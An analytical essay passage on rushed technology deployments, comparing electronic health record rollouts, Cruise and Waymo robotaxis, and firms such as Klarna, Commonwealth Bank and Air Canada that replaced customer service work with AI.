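Vendors also had to divert programmers to complex certification requirements, which left little capacity to improve products in response to users' experience, according to *The HITECH Era in Retrospect* (Halamka and Tripathi, 2017). John Halamka, a hospital technology chief who had supported the program under two presidents, told MDedge that 18 months was too short to turn a regulation into a highly usable product.

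The hurry favored large companies. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol, 2019) reports that the bigger vendors met the criteria sooner, and that by 2017 three of them held 66 percent of the market among acute care hospitals. A hospital that has paid for a complex installation is unlikely to change vendors soon, so the first vendor to sign a hospital kept nearly all of its business for years. This resembles the model by Choi and colleagues, in which firms race when the first one keeps most of the market.

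So vendors had good reason to race, and people who were involved say they did. But the evidence is weaker than in Boeing's case, because it consists of recollections rather than documents from the time. The government could also move the deadline, and it postponed the second stage of targets from 2013 to 2014.

### Pittsburgh and Seattle

Years before Congress acted, doctors in Pittsburgh published evidence that a hasty rollout could be dangerous. In October 2002 the city's children's hospital introduced a commercial ordering system in all departments within six days. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether the system had saved lives. They studied 1,942 children whom other hospitals had sent there for specialized care, comparing the 13 months before the change with the 5 months after.

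Before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80 percent). Afterward, 36 of 548 died (6.57 percent). At the earlier rate, about 15 would have died. Adjusted for other factors that affect mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.94 to 5.55).

A very sick child may need several drugs within minutes of arrival, and the new system delayed them. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that doctors might have to click 10 to 20 times for a child entering intensive care, whereas a handwritten order took seconds. While a pharmacist was working on an order, the doctor could not enter another. Nurses, who used to prepare urgent drugs from a cabinet near the bedside, had to wait for the order to pass through the computer. Staff could not enter orders in advance because the hospital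 did not register children in the system until they arrived, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006). According to Morgan (2007), in *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?*, the hospital had trained its staff three months before the switch, which gave them time to forget what they had learned.

Seattle's children's hospital introduced electronic ordering about a year after Pittsburgh, with a different result. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) examined 2,533 admissions to the hospital's intensive care unit. The death rate was 4.22 percent in the 13 months before the change and 3.46 percent in the 13 months after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 284 children who came from other hospitals, the rate fell from 9.6 to 6.29 percent.

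The Seattle hospital used the same ordering system as Pittsburgh, but its leaders first worked with Pittsburgh's to find out what had gone wrong there. They prepared order sets, ready-made lists of the usual orders for a condition, so that doctors had less to enter. They kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency and stressed that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face. Del Beccaro and colleagues considered the lessons from Pittsburgh essential to their success. Like the waiting firms in Choi and colleagues' model, the Seattle hospital had the advantage of learning from another's mistakes, though in this case children may have died from them.

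The studies of the two hospitals don't match well enough to be treated as an experiment in which only the preparation differed. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), in which seven specialists compared the studies, called them "almost non-comparable". The Pittsburgh researchers followed transferred children throughout the hospital, while those in Seattle studied one unit where transfers were a small minority. With only 284 transferred children, the Seattle study could have missed a modest rise in deaths, although a tripling would have been hard to miss.

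The Pittsburgh result is also open to dispute. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) pointed out that the hospital had moved its drug supply to a central pharmacy and changed staff roles at the same time. *These Are the Technologies That Try Men's Souls* (Gesteland, Nebeker and Gardner, 2006) objected that nobody had measured the delays that supposedly killed the children. The period studied after the change was short and fell mostly in winter, but deaths were also higher than in the same five months a year earlier.

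These objections weaken the case against the software more than the case against the rollout, since most of the other changes were part of the rollout. A much-discussed success is also hard to attribute to the software. At a children's hospital in California, deaths fell by 20 percent after electronic ordering began, but the hospital had also created rapid response teams and changed its intensive care staffing. Christopher Longhurst, who led the study, stressed in Friedman (2010) that the result was only a correlation. An adult intensive care unit in Riyadh, whose staff had spent the previous year preparing order sets, saw no change in deaths. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) suggests that the unit gained little because its paper forms were already good.

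Pittsburgh's deployment was premature even if the software caused few of the deaths. Gesteland and colleagues thought the hospital might not have foreseen a rise in deaths but should have foreseen delays in giving drugs. A timed rehearsal with one imaginary patient would probably have revealed the delay, and an emergency exception like Seattle's would have taken very little to add.

The evidence that competition caused the rush is slight. Gesteland and colleagues wrote that "pressure to deploy" had stifled common sense, but that pressure may not have come from a rival. The Pittsburgh researchers said the hospital wanted to be among the first American children's hospitals to do all its ordering electronically. It was also responding to a famous 1999 report on medical errors and to the Leapfrog Group, an organization of large employers that promoted electronic ordering. Wanting to be among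 the first suggests that the hospital sought prestige, but it doesn't show that the hospital expected to lose patients by taking a few more months.

### Tests of the software after the subsidy

In 2018 Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, a hospital group, and colleagues tested how well emergency physicians could use the systems that hospitals had bought. At each of four sites, 12 to 15 physicians did the same tasks for imaginary patients. Two sites used Epic's software and two used Cerner's. One task was to prescribe a steroid in doses that decrease over several days. The share of physicians who got it wrong ranged from 16.7 percent at the best site to 50 percent at the worst. Physicians made fewer errors on the other tasks, and at some sites they made none.

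Few physicians took part, and in a real hospital a pharmacist might have caught the mistakes. But these were trained doctors using the software they worked with every day. The sites also differed widely even when they had the same vendor, so how a hospital sets up the software matters as well as the original design.

To test the warnings, researchers took 13 types of error from a large database of medication reports and tried to repeat them on 16 ordering systems. Almost 80 percent of the dangerous order types went through without a warning, either easily or with a small workaround, according to *Report of the Evidence on Health IT Safety and Interventions* (Graber, Johnston and Bailey, 2016).

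The Leapfrog Group runs a larger test each year, in which hospitals enter dangerous prescriptions for imaginary patients into their own systems. David Classen of the University of Utah and colleagues analyzed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals. The average system caught 54 percent of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 66 percent in 2018. By then it caught 86 percent of the simpler problems, such as allergies, but only 46 percent of those that required more information about the patient, such as kidney function. Hospitals chose whether to take part, so the national average may have been worse.

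A hospital with a perfect score could still be unsafe. Doctors who see too many warnings start to ignore them, as Colicchio and colleagues note, so a vendor that adds warnings can raise its software's test score while making the software worse to use on a ward.

Even with these faults, electronic ordering seems to prevent more medication errors than it causes. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pools earlier studies that compared it with paper. Hospitals with electronic ordering had about half as many medication errors (a ratio of 0.46, from 16 studies) and half as many preventable injuries from drugs (0.47, from six studies). Most of the studies compared a hospital before and after the change, and the analysis excluded studies of children, so it can't settle the argument about Pittsburgh. In Pennsylvania, reports of safety events fell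 by 27 percent after hospitals introduced electronic records. Doctors in Flint, Michigan, used data combined from electronic records to help show that contaminated water was poisoning children.

A new electronic record system is probably most dangerous in its first weeks. The Institute of Medicine took this view because staff are still learning the system and tend to improvise when something doesn't work. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a review of hospitals that replaced one system with another, provides some support. At one large academic health system, safety reports about children's medicines rose fivefold after the switch, then returned to their earlier level. However, a study of Medicare patients found no link between such a change and harmful events overall. If most of the extra risk is in the first weeks, a hospital can avoid much of it by starting with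 one ward and keeping extra staff on hand, without giving up the later benefits.

### Certification rules and false certificates

In 2012 the Institute of Medicine called poor usability one of the greatest threats to patient safety. It wanted software vendors to register with the government and report deaths and injuries linked to their products. It also proposed an independent federal agency to investigate these reports, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. If these steps weren't enough, it wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate the software. Federal officials later planned a safety center without investigative powers, but Congress did not fund it. In 2016 Congress also removed most record software from the FDA's authority over medical devices.

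The government added usability to its certification rules, but the tests were easy. The 2015 rules required a vendor to test its product on at least ten people, who did not have to resemble the doctors and nurses who would use it. Pew Charitable Trusts found one test with the instruction to open a patient's record and "enter a new lab order". Any order would have counted as a success, so the test could not show whether a doctor might choose the wrong one. Vendors also ran these tests before hospitals adapted the software, although the variation between Ratwani's four sites suggests that adaptation can make a large difference.

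Some vendors didn't meet even these standards. In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sold electronic records software to doctors' offices, agreed to pay $155 million to settle the Justice Department's claims that it had obtained certification by deceit. The test required software to retrieve drug codes from a standard database. According to the department, the company instead typed the 16 codes it needed for the test directly into its program. eClinicalWorks did not admit liability.

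In January 2020 another vendor, Practice Fusion, agreed to pay $145 million. It admitted taking money from an opioid maker in return for on-screen alerts meant to increase prescriptions of the maker's drugs. The settlement also covered claims that it had falsely certified its software. The eClinicalWorks case is more relevant to haste, because a vendor without a certificate would have lost customers to certified rivals. But a company without rivals might also cheat on a test for money. Neither settlement shows how many patients were harmed.

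In September 2017, four months after the eClinicalWorks settlement, ONC relaxed its checks. Vendors could now declare that they met 30 of the certification criteria, about half of the total, instead of having a laboratory test them. ONC also stopped requiring random inspections of certified products so that inspectors could concentrate on complaints. This may have been a sensible use of a small staff, but inspectors who wait for complaints will miss faults that users don't notice. eClinicalWorks's customers, for example, had not discovered on their own that its software recognized only 16 codes in the test.

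Many vendors' contracts had prevented hospitals from telling others about safety faults. The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, barred vendors of certified software from restricting such communication, although ONC did not issue the detailed rules until 2020. The Act also created penalties for vendors that obstruct the exchange of records and required new criteria for software used in the care of children.

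By 2026 almost every American hospital had a certified electronic health record, but the independent investigator that the Institute of Medicine wanted still did not exist. Policy was again moving toward lighter regulation. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing or revising more than half of the certification criteria to cut vendors' costs. Halamka and Tripathi had similarly recommended in 2017 that certification be limited to the exchange of records, so that programmers could spend their time on what users wanted. Their argument is reasonable if hospitals can easily reject bad software, but this is difficult once the software is installed.

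### Why the harm was hard to see and the software hard to replace

A patient who dies after receiving a drug late was usually very ill already, and a doctor may never learn that an on-screen menu contributed to a mistake. In Pittsburgh, researchers at the hospital discovered the rise in deaths only because they were looking for an improvement.

Graber and colleagues reviewed several reporting systems and found that they differ in the harm they attribute to electronic records. Pennsylvania's safety authority found nearly 3,100 events related to electronic records between 2004 and 2012, and classed only one as causing significant harm. A database of malpractice claims from 2012 and 2013 contained 248 relevant cases, more than 80 percent of which involved moderate or severe harm. The results differ mostly because of who reports and why, since hospital staff often report near misses, while patients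 seldom sue over them. In another collection, almost a third of the reports that staff had labeled as involving computers did not involve them. None of these sources gives a rate of harm per patient, so a regulator can't easily tell whether a rule has worked.

Surveys suggest that official reports miss many safety incidents. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a national survey in Switzerland, nearly a quarter of physicians said they had experienced a safety incident related to electronic records in the previous four weeks. Those were the physicians' own judgments, and Swiss hospitals may differ from American ones, but even a much lower rate would mean far more incidents than the few hundred a year in Pennsylvania's records.

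High switching costs weaken market discipline. Carcillo doubted that administrators would stop using a system "they paid a lot of money for" unless an agency forced them to. Replacing a system means another expensive installation and another risky period while staff learn new screens. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX because airlines had other aircraft, but a hospital that has given up paper can manage only briefly without its software, so it has to repair the software while doctors are using it to treat patients.

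## Cruise and Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco

On October 24, 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. Three weeks earlier, a Cruise car had dragged a woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept operating in the city. The two companies offered the same kind of service on the same streets under the same regulators, so comparing them is unusually close to a controlled comparison.

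### Cruise's plan for ten cities

In January, Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise and Waymo hoped to expand their service without safety drivers, the employees who sit behind the wheel and take over in tricky situations. San Francisco's transportation officials asked the state to slow them down, but that August the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, let both firms charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

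Cruise was the more ambitious of the two. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) reports that it had launched a service from scratch in Phoenix and Austin in 90 days and had an internal target of 10 cities by the end of 2023. Cruise also had to justify its cost. GM lost around $2 billion on it in 2022, while the promised revenue for 2025 was $1 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader*. In remarks reported in EV inFocus' *No lithium market rebound this year*, GM's finance chief defended that promise and complained that some large competitors had no driverless cars on the road but "still get a lot of valuation credit".

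The evidence about competition with Waymo in particular comes from insiders. Off the Kuff's *Another look at Cruise* quotes a November 2023 New York Times article in which insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. Craig Glidden, who became Cruise's president after the accident, said in an interview republished by The Star (2024) that Cruise "was really moving fast and other competitors were not".

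These accounts suggest that Cruise hoped for a large first-mover advantage. But the insiders spoke after the accident, and Glidden had reason to criticize the previous management. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The report mentions a pending request to expand the fleet, but it covers Cruise's dealings with regulators, not how the company judged its cars' safety. The evidence that rivalry set Cruise's pace is fairly good, but no document like Boeing's shows managers giving up a safeguard for a commercial reason.

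Cruise had some warning that it was growing too fast. About a week after the CPUC's decision in August, one of its cars collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to scale back. Michigan Public (2023) cites one report that remote staff had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles, and another that Cruise's internal documents described its cars' difficulty detecting children.

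### The accident of October 2, 2023

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against the signal. The Cruise car sped up throughout the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way. She cleared the lane, but oncoming traffic then blocked her path, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour.

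The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had, and its left front wheel ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

Analysts disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided her. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise filed with the law firm's report, calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. The car gave the command to brake about half a second later. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024) is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, because the car had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan and failed to recognize that they were about to collide.

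If the robotaxi had treated the first collision as a reason to brake, it would have had about 2.1 seconds to react. Exponent estimates that a person needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so most drivers would have been too late. But robotaxi companies say their cars react faster than people, so Koopman's criticism is fair, although the Nissan's driver still bears most of the blame for the first few seconds.

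The Cruise car was responsible for what happened next:

1. It came to a stop, but its software had the woman's position wrong and concluded that something had hit the car's side.
2. For a side collision of that kind, the software called for the car to pull over instead of staying where it was.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place.
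4. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it drove off with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 miles per hour.
5. One wheel slipped because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software detected a fault and stopped the car after 20 feet. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

A camera on the car's left side showed her legs throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

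The car pulled over after the impact because stalled robotaxis had been blocking traffic and emergency vehicles. But Cruise did not require a human check before the car moved again. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for their confirmation, or having a safety driver, would have prevented the dragging.

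A safety driver in every car would have defeated the purpose of the business, but requiring a car to stay put after a collision until someone had checked what happened would only have blocked a lane for a short time. Cruise could also have known before any accident that a driver who hits something should stop and find out what it was. By that standard the deployment was premature, though nobody has shown that Cruise left out the check because it was in a hurry.

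### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise director told colleagues that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise met with regulators that day. Senior executives were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the Cruise car alone and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise's press staff were still telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

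Cruise met the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, on October 3. In both meetings its staff tried to play a 45-second video of the accident over a poor internet connection, then waited for questions without mentioning the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the video within hours, but the DMV didn't receive a copy for ten days and first heard about the car's second movement from another agency. San Francisco's police, fire and transportation officials saw the video play properly on the afternoon of October 3, noticed the movement and asked about it.

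The California Public Utilities Commission (2023) filed a sworn statement from an analyst who said that a Cruise employee had not mentioned the dragging or offered a video. The employee remembered offering one, and some internal messages support this.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators. But the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the accident.

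Cruise's engineers and safety staff also asked on October 3 whether the company should ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it. This was defensible on the numbers alone, since Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before. Human drivers would have had about two crashes with serious injuries over that distance, at the rate Waymo now uses for them in San Francisco.

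But the average was the wrong measure, because the engineers had just learned of a specific fault that could recur in other cars. Cruise could at least have kept the cars off the road for the few weeks it took to write an update.

### From suspension to closure

The DMV's suspension took effect immediately, 22 days after the accident. The FAA had let the 737 MAX fly for more than four months after its first crash. Within days Cruise paused driverless service everywhere, and on November 2 it filed a recall of the software in 950 cars, with an update that would have kept the car still after the October 2 collision. Vogt resigned on November 20, and in December Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce.

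The penalties came later and were small. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise would pay the CPUC $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it had withheld information. In September 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports (Chapman, 2024, in *NHTSA*). The criminal case added $500,000. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, roughly what Cruise lost every five hours in 2023, when its losses reached $3.48 billion.

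California could act so quickly partly because the DMV could suspend Cruise's permits immediately if it thought the public was at risk, and Cruise then had to show that it had corrected the problem. The cause was also easy to trace because the car had recorded the accident from several angles, whereas a late dose in a hospital may leave no sign that software was to blame. Few people depended on Cruise, since passengers could take a taxi, a bus or a Waymo.

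The DMV suspended Cruise both for the car's behavior and for the company's failure to disclose it. Quinn Emanuel called the order a "self-inflicted wound". If Cruise had described the dragging on October 3, it might have faced only a recall and a shorter pause. The case therefore doesn't show that regulators would act as fast against a company that was open about a similar fault.

Cruise did change its practices. In April 2024 it returned to the road in Phoenix with human drivers, and in May it began testing the software again with two safety drivers in each car. Its two presidents and a new chief safety officer all had to approve each step toward wider deployment. But there was little time to see whether the changes worked before GM stopped funding the robotaxi business on December 10, 2024. GM had put more than $8 billion into it by that spring. Fortune (2024) reported that GM's chief executive,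 Mary Barra, cited the time and expense required and "an increasingly competitive market". Competition, which had encouraged Cruise to expand quickly, also gave GM a reason to leave the business once Cruise had fallen behind.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles.

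| Type of crash | Waymo, all cities | Human drivers, all cities | Waymo, San Francisco | Human drivers, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Waymo had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have had about 93. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

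Waymo stands to benefit from these results, but it takes its crashes from reports that federal rules require, and it publishes enough data for others to repeat the analysis. The figures for human drivers come from police records, which miss many crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32 percent of them are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It does not adjust the human rate for serious injuries, which if anything makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

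Other limits are harder to correct for. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, since Americans drive nearly 100 million miles per death. The comparison also leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have contributed to without touching anyone, and stalled cars that block fire engines.

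Waymo has also had failures. In February 2024 it recalled its software because two of its cars had hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed in Phoenix. In December 2025 it issued another recall because its cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported further violations even after Waymo first tried to fix the problem. The following month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The school bus violations barely affect Waymo's injury statistics, but they were serious, because children may step out from behind a stopped bus.

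### Why the comparison is not an experiment

It is tempting to conclude that Waymo succeeded because it was careful. But the two firms differed in other ways:

- **Age.** Waymo began as a Google project around 2010, and Cruise started in 2013. Waymo had offered driverless rides around Phoenix since 2020, while Cruise opened its driverless service in San Francisco in 2021.
- **Funding.** Both were expensive, but Cruise depended on a carmaker that had promised investors $1 billion in revenue by 2025.
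- **Technology.** The firms used different software, and a Waymo car might have handled the same accident better for reasons unrelated to the pace of expansion.

Luck also mattered. Nobody has shown what a Waymo car would have done if the Nissan had thrown the woman in front of it. By then Waymo's cars had driven only about seven million miles without a human driver, not many more than Cruise's. Most of the evidence for Waymo's safety came later, so it can't show that Waymo was already much safer than Cruise in 2023.

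Waymo and Cruise competed in the same city, but Waymo expanded more slowly. This weakens competition as an excuse for Cruise, because it suggests the company had some choice about its pace. Still, the pressure on the two firms was unequal. Waymo was the leader and had a rich parent, so it could wait longer than Cruise, which had to justify its losses.

### Robotaxi competition in late 2026

Waymo has since passed Cruise's old target. By September 2026 it had more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities and was giving over 500,000 rides a week, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026). It had just begun paid driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

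San Francisco again has a second robotaxi company, Amazon's Zoox, which is competing with Waymo by offering free rides in a vehicle of a very different design (TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026)). Zoox was also starting tests in Houston and San Diego with human supervisors on board.

Tesla is much further behind in fleet size. *Tesla Robotaxi vs Waymo* (Hale, 2026) counts about 34 Tesla robotaxis against roughly 3,000 for Waymo, though the Waymo figure is lower than MATR's and both are rough. Tesla hopes to develop the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars until it needs no supervision. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls this route a "false summit", meaning that good driver assistance can look closer to full self-driving than it is. Waymo would benefit if regulators and customers believed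 this, but Cruise's accident gives the warning some support, because its car could handle millions of miles of ordinary traffic and still fail to detect a person underneath it.

GM now applies what it learned from Cruise to privately owned cars. Barra told Fortune (2026) that this suits the company better than running a taxi fleet.

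## Companies that replaced customer service staff with AI

A wrong answer from a company's AI assistant is easier to miss than a robotaxi accident. Often nobody reviews the conversation, and the customer loses some money or spends an afternoon on the phone. People therefore tend to discover the harm by chance. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, staff noticed a problem, and at Air Canada a passenger did, with the help of a screenshot. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, seems to have discovered on its own that it still needed people. Where there is evidence of the companies' motives, it points more to costs and investors than to a rival's product.

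### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company, announced on February 27, 2024, that an AI assistant using OpenAI's technology had been live worldwide for a month and had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. It also reported that customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent.

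Klarna stopped recruiting after adopting AI. It had laid off about 700 employees in 2022, but TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* explains that those layoffs were unconnected to its AI assistant.

The launch figures are hard to interpret. If 700 agents had shared 2.3 million conversations in a month, each would have handled about 3,300, with roughly three minutes of working time for each. Either Klarna's agents used to handle several chats at once, or many of these conversations were simple enough that a person would also have finished them quickly. If the assistant got the simple questions and people kept the hard ones, comparing its 2 minutes with the earlier 11 makes it look better than it was.

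Klarna had financial reasons to move fast. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had begun 2023 with steep losses and was approaching profitability and considering selling shares to the public. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profits by $40 million. That is about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents, so most of the gain could have come from lower staffing costs. A company seeking investors also has a reason to publicize good results after only a month. Sequoia Capital, one of Klarna's investors, later interviewed its chief executive in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*. This is fair evidence of pressure from costs and investors, but it doesn't show that Klarna feared losing customers to a competitor with a better chatbot.

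By August 2025 Klarna had rehired some of its human customer service staff, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Chum (2026) writes in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* that the company found it needed experts for complicated cases. The headline's claim that Klarna dismissed 700 workers is wrong, so the article isn't the most reliable source, but its explanation is plausible, because an assistant that handles two-thirds of chats probably leaves the difficult ones to people.

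The rehiring suggests that Klarna planned poorly, letting its human staff shrink before it knew how many people the remaining work required. It doesn't show that the assistant was bad at the work it did. Keeping more staff for a few months would have reduced the expected savings, but Klarna could easily have reversed that decision.

Klarna was growing in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) reports that in the third quarter, purchases through Klarna rose 24 percent in the United States and 7 percent elsewhere. New customers more than made up for any who left because of poor service.

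Klarna is also giving AI more to do. On November 17 it introduced an assistant that works through WhatsApp and iMessage and, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), finds a product and buys it for the customer. A mistake could now lead to an unwanted purchase as well as a wrong answer. Klarna opened a waitlist and began with a small group of users, as EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* reports, whereas its 2024 assistant was already running in 23 markets when the company announced it.

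### Commonwealth Bank and the missing 2,000 calls

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, introduced a voice bot on its customer inquiry line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they wanted and, if necessary, passed them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. It also checked callers' identities and told them their balances. A spokesperson said the technology was "making it easier and faster for customers to get help".

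In July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable* reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But the employees' union argued in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. When the bank wouldn't disclose its call volumes, the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

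The bank reversed the job cuts in August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that the 45 jobs were not redundant, and that it had apologized to the employees. The employees could keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. According to the Finance Sector Union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months.

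The bank's claim and the union's could both be true, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week away from staff while other causes add more than that. According to a case study by Microsoft, which supplies much of the bank's call center software, the call centers handle 50,000 calls a day. The claimed reduction was therefore less than 1 percent of the total, and an ordinary busy month could offset it.

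Even if total demand had stayed the same, 2,000 fewer calls a week would not obviously have justified cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours, so each of those calls would have had to take an employee 51 minutes, which is longer than a balance check takes. The bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on to staff, and saving less than half a minute on each would have been enough to account for the 45 jobs. But the bank could have measured that before telling staff their jobs were redundant.

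This was a failure of planning. Neither the bank nor the union blamed the reversal on wrong answers from the bot, which may have done its simple job well. ITPro sensibly concluded that companies should wait a few months after introducing such a tool before starting redundancies. Waiting would have cost Commonwealth Bank a few months' wages for 45 people. The bank's apology could not undo the weeks those people spent worrying about paying their bills, which waiting would have spared them.

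It is unclear whether competition pushed the bank to move quickly. The union called the cuts "a cynical cost-cutting exercise", which fits the facts, but the union was a party to the dispute. The managers interviewed in Microsoft's case study attribute the timing of their wider AI project to customers who had come to expect instant help, and to the approaching end of the bank's old chatbot. The bank started using Microsoft's tools in their "product infancy", when there were "a lot of unknowns", and in November 2024 launched what was then the country's first generative AI chatbot in banking. The chief executive, Comyn (2026), has since argued for speed in *The AI future Australia chooses to build*, writing that the bank won't get everything right but that "the bigger mistake would be to let caution become delay". These statements show ambition and perhaps some fear of missing out, but in them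 neither the managers nor Comyn name a competitor or explain why the job cuts had to come a month after the bot.

The reversal saved 45 jobs, but the bank later cut technology jobs, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). By November 2026 it was on course to have shed 1,000 jobs by the end of the year, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). AI accounts for only some of these losses, since Australian banks are also moving work abroad. That month, the heads of the four largest banks had to answer questions in parliament about both. Ed Husic, who chairs the banking committee, publicly questioned whether directors' insurance would cover boards that adopt AI without thinking through the consequences.

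### Air Canada's "misleading words"

Air Canada's case is about a wrong answer from its chatbot. It contains no evidence that the airline had replaced anyone, but the chatbot was answering the kind of question that an employee would otherwise have answered.

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that a passenger who had already traveled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, Air Canada did not allow applications after travel, as stated on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduction on November 17.

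Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the conversation. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund and later argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers.

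British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on February 14, 2024. It thought the airline was in effect treating its chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

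Either the technology or whoever wrote its replies was at fault for the wrong answer, but an employee could have caught it in a few minutes by comparing it with the correct policy on the airline's website. Under Hand's rule, such a quick check was worth making even if each error cost a customer only a few hundred dollars. People at the airline made a separate decision to refuse to pay after admitting the mistake.

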